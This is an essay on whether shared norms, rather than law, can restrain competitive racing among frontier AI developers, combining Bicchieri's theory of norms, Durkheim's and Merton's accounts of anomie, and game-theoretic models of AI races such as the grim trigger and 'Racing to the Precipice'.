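# Whether shared norms can restrain competition among AI developers

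## Norms, commitments and competitive pressure

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, and to delay or withhold any that prove too risky. These companies also compete for customers, investors and researchers, and each knows that it may fall behind if it keeps its promise while its rivals do not. The question is whether norms, meaning rules that people follow largely because others do, can hold under that pressure without legal enforcement.

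The worry is common in writing on AI safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists races between developers among its "risk amplifiers". It argues that a race pushes companies to deploy systems before testing them properly, which makes every other kind of harm from AI more likely and more severe.

### What a careful developer stands to lose

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In late 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese firms such as Moonshot compete with them. Some developers release open models, which anyone can download. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that these are only about four months behind closed models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. On that estimate, a leading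 developer that stopped improving its models for four months would find open models roughly level with its own.

Competitive pressure is the money, talent, standing or influence that a developer expects to lose by being slower or more careful than its rivals. It is easiest to see at Anthropic, which disclosed its finances in October 2026 before its initial public offering.

More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported. Customers can also leave quickly, since 83 per cent of first-half revenue came from usage and little from regular subscriptions, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Many customers would go on using the older models if Anthropic delayed a release by six months, so it would not necessarily lose four-fifths of its sales. But some would move,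 and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 gives an idea of how fast. Within weeks Astra accounted for about 13 per cent of the business spending on AI that the expense platform Ramp tracks, against about 8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*.

Developers also commit to paying for computing power years ahead, which adds to the competitive pressure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $900.9 billion, or about eleven years of revenue at October's pace. The company can cancel some of these deals but must pay for the rest whether or not it has a new model to sell, so a pause would cut its income and leave much of the cost in place.

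The importance of staff is harder to quantify. Anthropic lists the loss of key employees among its business risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, but almost any company would list the same risk.

Of the possible losses, safety-minded developers talk most about influence. A company at the frontier has a say in how governments and rivals treat AI, which it may lose if it falls behind. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that attributes to the company the remark "you can't do safety from second place". A company can also lose influence by refusing a customer. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later OpenAI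 announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. But Anthropic also benefited, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

Anthropic told investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits, as Yeni Şafak reported. This disclosure is limited evidence of a slowdown, because companies going public routinely disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter observed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and a warning of this kind doesn't indicate how large the slowdown would be. It does show that the company considers the trade-off real enough to mention.

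### What a norm is

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given a definition of norms that suits this problem, because it makes compliance depend on what people expect of one another. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, starts from situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. A rule for such a situation is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

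- They believe that enough of the others follow it. Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation.
- They believe that enough of the others expect them to follow it. This is a normative expectation. Some people need to believe, in addition, that the others may punish a breach.

The rule that a developer should let outside experts test a model before release is a norm among company heads if each would obey it as long as they thought their rivals did and would hold it against them if they didn't. For someone who would obey it whatever the others did, it is what Bicchieri calls a moral rule, to which commitment is, at least in principle, unconditional.

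A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it. Every developer may be willing to comply but be waiting for evidence that the others are willing too. Developers who cut corners do not necessarily reject the norm. They may just doubt that their rivals will follow it, in which case better information about what rivals do would help more than moral argument.

Secrecy makes such information scarce. Bicchieri notes that when people can hide breaches, a norm can have public support even if they often break it in private. She tentatively suggests that norms about private conduct may therefore last longer than others, then collapse quickly once people learn how common breaches are. Much of what matters in AI safety, such as how long a company tests a model and what it does with a bad result, happens out of rivals' sight.

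Bicchieri also distinguishes three reasons people comply with a norm. They may fear punishment, want to please others, or accept that others' expectations of them are legitimate. Only the last gives them a reason to comply when nobody is watching.

Two things complicate applying Bicchieri's theory to AI companies. The theory concerns individuals, and a company has expectations and preferences only in the sense that its managers do. Investors can press or replace those managers. There are also very few frontier developers. A norm in a large population can survive some cheating, but in a small group Bicchieri would expect practically every member to be a conditional follower. A single developer that does not comply may therefore be enough to stop the others from expecting compliance.

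Norm-based restraint means holding back because of shared expectations, conscience or reputation, without legal compulsion. Promises, contracts and laws can all support it, but each works differently from a norm. A promise comes from one party, which can revise it, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. Much of a promise's force comes from other people's disapproval of promise-breaking, which is itself a norm. A contract binds the parties who sign it, and a court can enforce it. Where Anthropic cannot cancel its computing deals, for example, it owes the money whether or not it uses the computers, as Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. A law binds people who never agreed to it, regardless of what they expect their rivals to do. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce put export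 restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled them for all customers to comply, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Two developers, one choice

A simple game shows why restraint is hard. Two developers, A and B, each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to be careful or careless. A careful developer tests thoroughly and delays a model when the tests go badly. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

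| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is careless** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The numbers represent everything a developer cares about, not only money. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), for example, describes the company's legal duty to weigh its shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Both developers do better when both are careful (3 each) than when both are careless (2 each), because accidents hurt the whole industry. According to the same filing, a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that affect all of them.

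If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being careless. If B is careless, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being careless. Either way, A gets one more point by being careless. The same is true for B, so both are careless and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is a small case of a collective action problem, in which each party does better by breaking a rule though all would be better off if all kept it. Talking beforehand does not help in a single round, because a promise to be careful doesn't change these numbers. Repeated dealings or penalties could change them.

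A norm could do the same. Suppose that a developer who is careless while its rival is careful loses c through guilt, blame or damage to its reputation, so its payoff falls from 4 to 4 − c. Once c is larger than 1, each developer prefers care whenever the other is careful, and the game becomes a stag hunt. It is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither is tempted to desert a partner who is sure to stay, but a hunter who waits for the stag goes hungry if the partner leaves.

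In a stag hunt both outcomes are stable. If both developers are careful, neither gains by changing course alone, and the same is true if both are careless. Everything turns on trust, and the numbers show how much of it a developer needs. Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will be careful. Then A can expect:

- from care, 3p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 2p;
- from carelessness, (4 − c)p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + (2 − c)p.

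Care is the better choice for A when p is greater than 1/c. If c is 1.5, A must think it more than two-thirds likely that B will be careful. If c is 2.5, a probability above 40 per cent is enough. If c is 1 or less, care is not the better choice even if A is certain that B will be careful.

Bicchieri describes the effect of a norm similarly. For those who follow it, a norm turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Her norm followers would rather see both sides cheat than cheat a cooperator, which in the table means a penalty between 2 and 3. She adds that some people never see the game this way. A norm follower therefore has to guess whether the other person does, and a single observed breach can lower p enough to end the cooperation.

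AI developers tend to talk as if they were playing a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX voiced support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will not do most of this alone. A conditional cooperator would say that, but so would a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who has nothing to lose by saying it and might persuade the others to slow down. Developers' conduct doesn't easily show which game they are playing either. The Standard reported that soon after Amodei's appeal, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter Astra, which a developer in either game might do on seeing a rival press ahead.

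### Three meanings of "check"

People who disagree about whether norms can check competition may have different things in mind. A norm might change everyday practice without developers giving up much. For example, they might publish their test results or give outside researchers early access because other developers do and because refusing would look bad. Mild blame is enough to make such precautions worthwhile when the sacrifice is small.

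A norm achieves more if it delays the loss of restraint. Developers still abandon restraint eventually, but later than they would have without the shared expectation. The value of the delay depends on what happens in the meantime. Two years could be enough for a legislature to act or for safety research to catch up, but neither might happen.

It is hardest to get a developer to stop while its rivals continue. In the table, that developer chooses care when the other is careless, and accepts 1 instead of 2. The penalty c doesn't apply here, because it falls only on a developer who undercuts a careful rival. A norm in Bicchieri's sense gives no reason to stop alone, since its followers comply on condition that others do. A developer that stops anyway must be following an unconditional moral rule, be under outside compulsion, or believe that carelessness would be worse for itself than the table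 assumes.

Evidence for one of these is only weak evidence for the others. If every frontier developer published its safety tests, that would show that norms influence everyday practice, but not whether any developer would stop while the others continued.

There are five main views on what could restrain AI developers. A person might hold one view about everyday practice and another about a developer stopping alone.

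- Competition without a shared moral order cannot restrain itself: the French sociologist Émile Durkheim held that a trade needs rules its members regard as binding and a group with the authority to uphold them, and that without these it falls into anomie, a state in which no accepted rules effectively govern conduct.
- Incentives decide what developers do, so a norm lasts only as long as keeping it pays better than breaking it.
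- Good practice spreads by example, because one developer's care puts pressure on its rivals to copy it.
- An industry can govern itself, with developers writing common rules and enforcing them on one another.
- Only law can hold rivals to restraint, since nothing weaker binds a developer that would rather not take part.

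## The view that competition without a shared moral order cannot restrain itself

In Bicchieri's account, a norm rests on what people expect of one another. Durkheim asked what sustains such expectations when people can gain by ignoring them. He thought norms could restrain competition only if a group with authority over the competitors backed them, and that modern business had lost the groups that once did so.

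### How rules form, and why they sometimes don't

In *The Division of Labor in Society*, first published in French in 1893, Durkheim (1933) asked why people come to depend more on society even as they become more individual. He attributed this to specialisation. People who do different work need one another, and he called the bond this creates organic solidarity. They still compete, but solidarity moderates the competition.

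Durkheim thought that rules normally grow out of specialised work without anyone designing them. People in two trades who deal with each other repeatedly form habits, which they eventually come to regard as obligations. He called the failure of this process the anomic division of labour, in which people depend on one another but no adequate rules govern their dealings.

Sometimes the process fails because people have too little contact. When markets spread from a single town to a whole country and beyond, producers could no longer see how much their customers needed, so they made too much or too little, and crises followed. The process can also fail because the contact is too new. Factories had changed relations between employers and workers too fast for the two sides to have reached a balance yet. In a footnote, Durkheim added a case in which people have enough contact, but the rules they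 need would require changes their society cannot make.

### What a contract leaves out

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer had argued that industrial societies could largely do without such rules, because people would coordinate through free contracts. Durkheim replied that contracts alone are not enough. Shared interest brings the parties together, but there is "nothing less constant than interest", and people who need each other today may be enemies tomorrow. The contract has to hold even when their interests change. But nobody can foresee everything that may happen while it is in force, or take the time to bargain over every contingency whenever they buy something or rent a room.

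Contract law fills the gaps with rules drawn from experience of other people's dealings. Under the French Civil Code of Durkheim's time, a seller whose own acts later caused the buyer to lose the property was liable whatever the contract said. A judge could give a debtor more time to pay. The parties also had to accept any consequences that fairness, custom or law attached to that kind of obligation, even if they had never discussed them. Courts refused to enforce some agreements, such as those with an illegal purpose. Custom added duties that were not in any code, especially in the professions. Two people who sign a contract therefore rely on many rules that neither of them made.

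An agreement between AI developers would have the same gaps. If two developers promised to delay any model that proved dangerous, they would have to settle what counts as dangerous, who runs the tests, what happens if one side disputes a result, and whether the promise covers a model that a company uses only internally. They could not provide for every case, and would rely on a shared understanding of how a careful developer behaves for the rest. Without one, each could interpret the gaps in its own favour.

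This argument is convincing about the need for background rules but less so about the need for morality, since a court or an arbitrator could supply many of the missing terms. To show that competitors also need rules they respect, Durkheim examined what happens to people without them.

### Why wants grow

In the chapter on anomie in *Suicide* (1897), Durkheim found that suicides rose during both financial crashes and booms. In Vienna, the number rose from 141 in 1872 to 216 in 1874, during a crash. In Italy, which prospered after unification, the rate rose from 31 per million in 1871 to 40.6 in 1877. Durkheim did not think poverty explained the increases, since poor places such as Ireland and Calabria had very few suicides. He concluded that crashes and booms both raise suicide by suddenly upsetting the social order.

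Durkheim's explanation starts from a difference between people and animals. An animal that has eaten enough stops wanting food. Most human wants, such as those for comfort and luxury, have no natural stopping point, and each gain makes people want more. Something outside the individual has to set a limit, and people have to consider that limit just, because those who feel entitled to more will not willingly hold back. He thought that a stable society provides this limit through a rough shared sense of what people in each occupation may reasonably hope for. A boom makes these expectations obsolete, and the public needs time to work out new ones. Meanwhile, people want more just when the old rules have lost their authority.

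Durkheim thought this state was temporary in most areas of life but chronic in trade and industry. Religion no longer taught rich and poor that there were higher things than wealth. Governments now served the economy they had once kept subordinate. The guilds that had regulated wages and prices were gone. Producers who would have expected modest gains from selling only in their neighbourhood could now sell to almost the whole world, and saw no limit to what they might gain.

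The statistics give this last step only weak support. In France between 1878 and 1887, 440 people per million in trade killed themselves each year and 340 in industry, against 240 in agriculture, where Durkheim believed the old rules had lasted best. But he also thought the liberal professions had strict moral rules, and his figure for them in Prussia is 832 per million, higher than the 754 for trade. (Where a country counted several professions separately, he gave only the highest rate.) He attributed suicide among intellectuals mainly to a different cause, a lack of attachment to any group. If he was right, a high suicide rate is not by itself a sign of anomie. And even if unlimited wants make business people miserable, those wants may not make them reckless with other people's safety.

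### The remedy: a group with authority

In 1893 Durkheim expected rules to form wherever people in different occupations dealt with one another closely and for long enough. In a preface he added to his first book in 1902, he called that explanation incomplete. Regular dealings produce habits, he argued, but a habit becomes a binding rule only when a group puts its authority behind it.

Durkheim (1957) argued in *Professional Ethics and Civic Morals*, lectures he drafted between 1898 and 1900, that society as a whole can't be that group because the public doesn't know enough about the work. People outside a trade condemn theft, but they barely notice a bookkeeper who is lax about the rules of accounting. Only colleagues understand such a lapse and care about it. Lawyers had an association that met regularly and elected a council to enforce its traditional rules, and soldiers and teachers had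 something similar. Manufacturers and merchants had no such body. They met only by chance or at occasional conferences, and any common life they had ended when the conference did. He thought that anyone who tried to write down what rival manufacturers owed each other or the public would come up with little more than vague phrases and mild disapproval of openly unfair competition.

Durkheim's remedy was the occupational group, or corporation, a single permanent public body for everyone in an industry. In the 1902 preface he described how it would differ from existing organisations.

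- It would be as large as the market. The medieval guilds belonged to particular towns, and he blamed their downfall on their failure to adapt when industry outgrew the town.
- It would have legal authority. The unions and employers' associations of his day were private bodies without power to regulate a trade, and the contracts they made with each other recorded which side was stronger at the time.
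- Employers and workers would organise separately, because their interests often conflict, and would send representatives to a common assembly.
- Parliament would lay down the general principles of industrial law, and each group would adapt them to its own industry, which the state was too remote to do well.

Durkheim also expected these groups to run schools, mutual aid and concerts. He thought that belonging to a group makes people less selfish, even apart from the group's rules. Hawkins (1994) argues that Durkheim's ideas about corporations changed considerably during his life, so the 1902 plan is only one version of them.

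Durkheim's plan is hard to apply to a trade as international as AI. He foresaw that international markets would need international organisation, but conceded that the European law of his time allowed only voluntary agreements between national corporations. Under such agreements, competitors in different countries would again be relying on contracts.

### When winning matters more than the rules

The American sociologist Robert Merton changed the meaning of the word anomie. *Social Structure and Anomie* (Merton 1938) distinguished the goals that a culture teaches people to pursue from the means it permits. Durkheim thought that people want too much when society fails to limit them. Merton thought that society itself puts pressure on people, by praising success so highly that they stop caring how they achieve it.

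Merton used sport as an example. When players care only about winning, not about winning within the rules, one may secretly punch the other team's star. He hides the punch because he still knows the rules, but he no longer feels much obligation to follow them. Merton used the term "innovation" for keeping an approved goal while dropping the approved means. A developer that shortened its safety tests to stay ahead would be doing the same. He also described groups that keep following a procedure after forgetting its purpose. A developer might similarly keep publishing safety reports that no longer influenced any decision.

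Merton thought that widespread rule-breaking required both the worship of success and scarce opportunity, so that many people want the same prize but few have a legitimate way to win it. This suggests that developers who have fallen behind, and can't catch up by careful methods, are the most likely to cut corners. Durkheim's theory suggests that the leading developers are. In *Suicide* he argued that anomie affects those at the top most, because people lower down at least have their ambitions limited by those above them. If leading developers turned out to be more careful than the ones chasing them, that would favour Merton's theory.

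Merton came closest to discussing agreements between rivals in a remark about international relations. He wrote that governments prized national power but had no well-organised legitimate means of pursuing it, so treaties became "scraps of paper".

In the 1990s the criminologists Steven Messner and Richard Rosenfeld built on Merton's work to explain why the United States had so much violent crime. Their institutional anomie theory is about the balance between the economy and other institutions, such as the family, schools and politics. Where the economy dominates, families arrange their lives around work and students value education mainly as a route to a job. Parents and teachers then have less power to instil restraint, and people increasingly use whatever means work.

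Researchers have tested the theory mainly on homicide. Messner and Rosenfeld compared countries and found lower homicide rates where governments did more to protect citizens from market forces. But *Institutional anomie and societal variations in crime* (2002), a critical appraisal, found the research quite limited and many of the theory's claims unexamined. *Institutions, Anomie, and Violent Crime* (2008), written by the theory's originators, still described the support as limited, though growing. Dolliver (2015), in *Cultural and Institutional Adaptation and Change in Europe*, followed European countries over 15 years and found that several different combinations of culture and institutions led to rises or falls in homicide.

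*Murder in the shadows* compares 108 countries and is closer to Durkheim's own idea, because it concerns respect for institutions rather than the strength of the economy. Homicide rates were lower where economic, political, family and religious institutions had more legitimacy. As with the other comparisons, the cause is hard to establish, since countries with trusted institutions differ from the rest in many other ways.

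Murder is also very different from a company's decision to release a model early. Corruption is somewhat closer to corporate wrongdoing, and one comparison of OECD countries found that the conditions for corruption and homicide were broadly consistent with Merton's version of the theory. But corruption is usually illegal, while a developer that tests a model for a week instead of a month may break no law. Crime rates can't directly show how people treat rules backed only by other people's expectations.

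### The argument in premises

Durkheim's case, applied to AI, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People in competition have no natural point at which they have gained enough.
2. They accept a limit for long only if they think it just. Fear and self-interest can secure a truce, but it will not last.
3. A limit acquires this standing from a group that has authority over the competitors, understands their work and outlasts any particular deal between them.
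4. AI developers have no such group.
5. Therefore any restraint among AI developers will last only as long as it suits them.

Durkheim died in 1917 and Merton's article dates from 1938, so the fourth premise and the predictions below are extrapolations from their ideas, not their own claims.

If the first premise is true, success will not make a developer more careful. A company that reaches its revenue target or builds a comfortable lead will set a higher target rather than spend the lead on longer tests. By contrast, a company that cuts corners only because it fears being overtaken would slow down once no rival was close.

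The second premise is that agreements last better when people think them fair than when they rest on convenience or force. Developers might all agree to wait because each of them happens to need time to build data centres, but they would start again as soon as the data centres were ready. They would probably often evade a rule that one powerful company or government had forced on them. A rule should hold better if the engineers who apply it think it is fair, especially when nobody is watching, as Bicchieri would also expect.

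If the third premise is right, a forum where companies exchange views will make little difference unless it can judge and penalise its members. The companies' common principles will also stay vague, because nobody has the authority to decide what "responsible" development requires in a particular case. Where a body does have that authority, its rules should be more specific and its members should break them less often. This may be the easiest of the predictions to test, since trades differ greatly in how well organised they are.

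Whether the fourth premise is true is a question of fact, and the answer may be different for companies and their employees, who could form an occupational group even if their employers do not.

If this conclusion is right, restraint should weaken during sudden growth, when people no longer know what a company can reasonably hope to earn or build, even if no rival has become more threatening. AI is also an extreme case of the newness that Durkheim blamed for anomie. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its money from models only a few months old. At that pace, a method of testing one generation of models may be out of date before anyone comes to regard using it as a duty.

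AI developers could help to test whether Durkheim was right in his original 1893 book or in the preface he added in 1902. There are only a few companies at the frontier, and their heads follow and respond to one another closely. Durkheim first argued that contact like this should eventually produce rules without any formal organisation, but in the preface he argued that it produces only habits, which a company can drop whenever it likes. If developers restrained themselves for years without a common body, that would be evidence against the third premise. Durkheim never indicated how long rules take to form, so finding none after a few years would not refute his original theory.

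### Does commerce civilise?

Many eighteenth-century writers, including Montesquieu, believed that commerce makes people gentler and more honest. A merchant who cheats loses customers, so trade teaches people to be reliable and to pay attention to what others want. The economist Albert Hirschman surveyed this idea and its rivals in a 1982 essay, *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*. One rival claim is that markets depend on moral habits inherited from earlier societies, but erode those habits and cannot replace them. Hirschman thought both sides could be right, since markets might erode a society's moral basis and renew it at the same time. Anyone who predicts a collapse would then have to explain why markets would erode that basis faster than they renew it.

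Durkheim could agree with much of this. He too believed that economic life draws people together, but he thought the outcome depended on whether there was an organised group. He might add that a returning customer is the easy case. The victims of an AI accident may never have bought anything from the developer, and a rival will not reward it for being patient. Commerce offers less practice in considering such people, although experiments on markets and morals can directly examine how trading affects behaviour towards outsiders.

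### Can anyone measure anomie?

The theory becomes circular if developers' broken promises are the only evidence of the anomie that is supposed to explain them. Criminologists have often measured anomie with a single statistic. Dolliver complained that they had done so inconsistently, and that Messner and Rosenfeld had given them little guidance. Better measurement may solve the problem. One measure with several components predicted national levels of homicide and theft fairly well, and *Revisiting Merton* (2006) concludes that Merton's framework still holds great promise if researchers define and measure its concepts properly.

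With AI developers, it would be simpler to start by examining the group. An observer can find out whether a body exists that includes every frontier developer, how often it meets, and whether it has ever disciplined a member. Durkheim distinguished lawyers from merchants on much the same grounds. This avoids circular reasoning because the observer doesn't need to know in advance how well the developers behave. But the second premise depends on whether members respect the body, and someone would have to ask them to find that out.

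### Whose rules?

Critics also say Durkheim assumed that a society has one set of values and that trouble comes only from a shortage of rules, when rules often serve the people who wrote them. In a preface to Durkheim's lectures on professional ethics, the sociologist Bryan Turner disputes the related and widespread view that Durkheim was a conservative who cared more about order than about change.

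The books partly support Turner. Durkheim did not think that any rule was better than none. After the chapter on anomie in *The Division of Labor*, he turned to what he called the forced division of labour, in which there are plenty of rules and the rules themselves cause the conflict. Class and caste systems kept people in work that did not suit their abilities, and once people stopped accepting the arrangement, only force could maintain it. He also wrote that no contract can be just while some people are born rich and others poor.

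A harder problem is that a group can have real authority and use it badly. In the 1902 preface, Durkheim maintained that putting any common interest before one's own has a moral character. By that standard, developers who made great personal sacrifices to build powerful AI as fast as possible could have a moral order too, and it would make them less careful. The guilds had authority, and he admitted that in their later years the masters worked harder to protect their privileges than to keep members honest. He answered that every institution decays at some point and that the remedy is reform, but he did not explain who would reform a guild whose members liked it as it was. His assemblies would have represented employers and workers, so the rest of the public, which bears much of the risk from AI, would have had to depend on the general principles parliament laid down.

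## The view that incentives decide what developers do

Durkheim accepted that self-interest could produce a truce between competitors, but he thought it would not last. Game theorists have worked out when such a truce would last. In their view, developers are careful if they benefit more from care than from carelessness, and a norm matters only if it changes those benefits. To predict whether a developer will keep to a rule, they ask how much it would gain by breaking the rule, how soon its rivals would notice, and what the rivals could do about it.

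### When a truce pays

In the game described earlier, two developers who play once are both careless and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3. Now suppose they play repeatedly with no fixed end, and each plans to be careful until the other is careless, and then to be careless forever. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger.

Let w be the weight that a developer puts on the next round compared with this one. If w is 0.9, 3 points in the next round are worth 2.7 points now. A developer that cheats gains 1 point in this round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3). A point in every later round is worth w + w² + w³ + … = w/(1 − w) points now. A developer does at least as well by taking care as by cheating when this sum is at least 1, which is when w is at least 1/2.

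Secrecy makes the truce harder to keep. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, a developer that cheats gains 1 + w and then loses only w²/(1 − w). Care is then the better choice only if w² is at least 1/2, so w must be at least about 0.71. If the rival takes four rounds to notice, w must be at least about 0.84.

The truce also depends on how long the developers expect the race to last. If there is a chance q that each round is the last, the effective weight on the next round falls to w(1 − q). A developer with a w of 0.9 that puts this chance at 30 per cent has an effective weight of 0.63, which is enough to sustain the truce if rivals notice cheating at once, but not if they need two rounds. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent, its effective weight is 0.45 and the truce fails in both cases. A widespread belief that somebody is about to win for good could therefore end restraint even if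 it is wrong.

If there is only one round, developers have no later rounds to consider, so they will be careful only if carelessness is punished. Carelessness gains a developer 1 point whatever its rival does, so the probability of the sanction times its size must exceed 1. A developer with a 50 per cent chance of being caught must stand to lose more than 2 points, and one with a 10 per cent chance more than 10. Because this sanction applies to any careless developer, it works even on one that expects its rival to cheat, whereas the blame in the stag hunt fell only on a developer that undercut a careful rival.

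Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, applied similar reasoning to the proposal that AI companies slow down together, which people in the industry call pacing. In their model, two firms that care only about profit choose how fast to develop AI, while knowledge of how to make it safe advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

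The result depends on the size of the risk. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed.

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep up a joint slowdown, because either would earn more by racing.
- If the risk is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and endless racing is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.
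- Between the two limits, both pacing and racing are stable.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. (The risk here is a rate per unit of time, so it can exceed 1.) Between these limits, a firm that expects its rival to pace will pace, and one that expects a race will race, so incentives alone do not decide what happens. A norm could determine the outcome in this range without changing anyone's profits.

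Fudenberg and Koh also let firms keep new AI models secret until release. In the middle range, pacing then holds only if the delay before release is short enough, for the same reason that slow detection raises the required w from 0.5 to 0.71. If the risk is high enough, pacing holds however long the delay, because a firm that raced in secret would endanger itself. But the firms in the model know exactly how large the risk is, whereas real developers disagree about it, and one that thinks the risk is small may race when its rivals would prefer to pace.

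### A race with one winner

Retaliation is useless if the first developer to succeed wins everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

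A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all n teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains d × s × e/µ. It also adds d to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of d/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(e × n), or take full precautions if that figure is 1 or more. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per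 cent.

The other figures in this table also come from the paper's formulas with µ at 2.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them and, less intuitively, more information all raise the risk in this model. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader only has to go fast enough to make it pointless for the second team to try to overtake. It sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity, so a narrow lead means few precautions, whereas a team that didn't know the race was close would take fewer risks.

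There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams gamble, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

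The finding about information does not necessarily contradict Bicchieri, whose theory implies that developers willing to cooperate need to know more about one another. Armstrong and colleagues modelled knowledge of how capable rivals are, whereas a norm requires knowledge of how carefully they behave. Developers may find it hard to show how careful they are without also revealing how capable they are, since rivals can use a published test of a model's dangerous abilities to judge how good the model is.

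The model's prediction about leaders also differs from Durkheim's. He would expect a company with a comfortable lead to aim higher, but in the model a large enough lead makes the winner perfectly safe. The model's prediction fits the results of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), a study with human players in which fear of falling behind helped to explain unsafe choices and attitudes to risk did not.

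The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most existing models assume winner-takes-all races. That is a strong assumption for an industry in which several companies already sell similar products. The review also notes that researchers have not yet worked out how users' trust or a public scandal would change developers' incentives.

### Copying whoever does best

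*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many steps, in which developers earn something at each step and a large prize at the end. Precautions cost money, and a developer that skips them moves s times as fast, but one that always skips them loses everything with probability p. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional ones start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

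In this model, developers from a population of 100 race in pairs, and the less successful tend to copy the more successful. Unsafe conduct can therefore spread without anyone calculating a best strategy or deciding that safety is not worthwhile.

If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two developers share the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe developers finish s times as fast and lose their winnings with probability p. The developers as a group are therefore better off safe when s(1 − p) < 1, which is equivalent to p > 1 − 1/s.

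Safe conduct spreads only when the risk is higher than this. Against one safe rival and one unsafe rival, a safe developer wins half a prize in total, because it loses to the unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes, again multiplied by s(1 − p). Safety has the advantage only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, unsafe development spreads and the developers earn more from it. Above 78 per cent, the danger is so great that safe development spreads by itself. In between, the developers would all do better if they were all safe, but unsafe development takes over. With five developers in each race instead of two, this middle range extends to 94 per cent, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

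Conditional developers make little difference in a short race, because an unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round, before they start copying it, and still takes the whole prize. They matter much more in a long race, where the earnings at each step outweigh the distant prize. As with the grim trigger, the threat of retaliation works when a cheat has enough later earnings to lose. Suppose that each step is worth 4 to the two developers together, precautions cost each of them 1, and nobody catches unsafe conduct. According to the paper's formulas, developers that are always safe have the advantage over unsafe ones only if p is above 64 per cent, but conditional developers have it if p is above 25 per cent.

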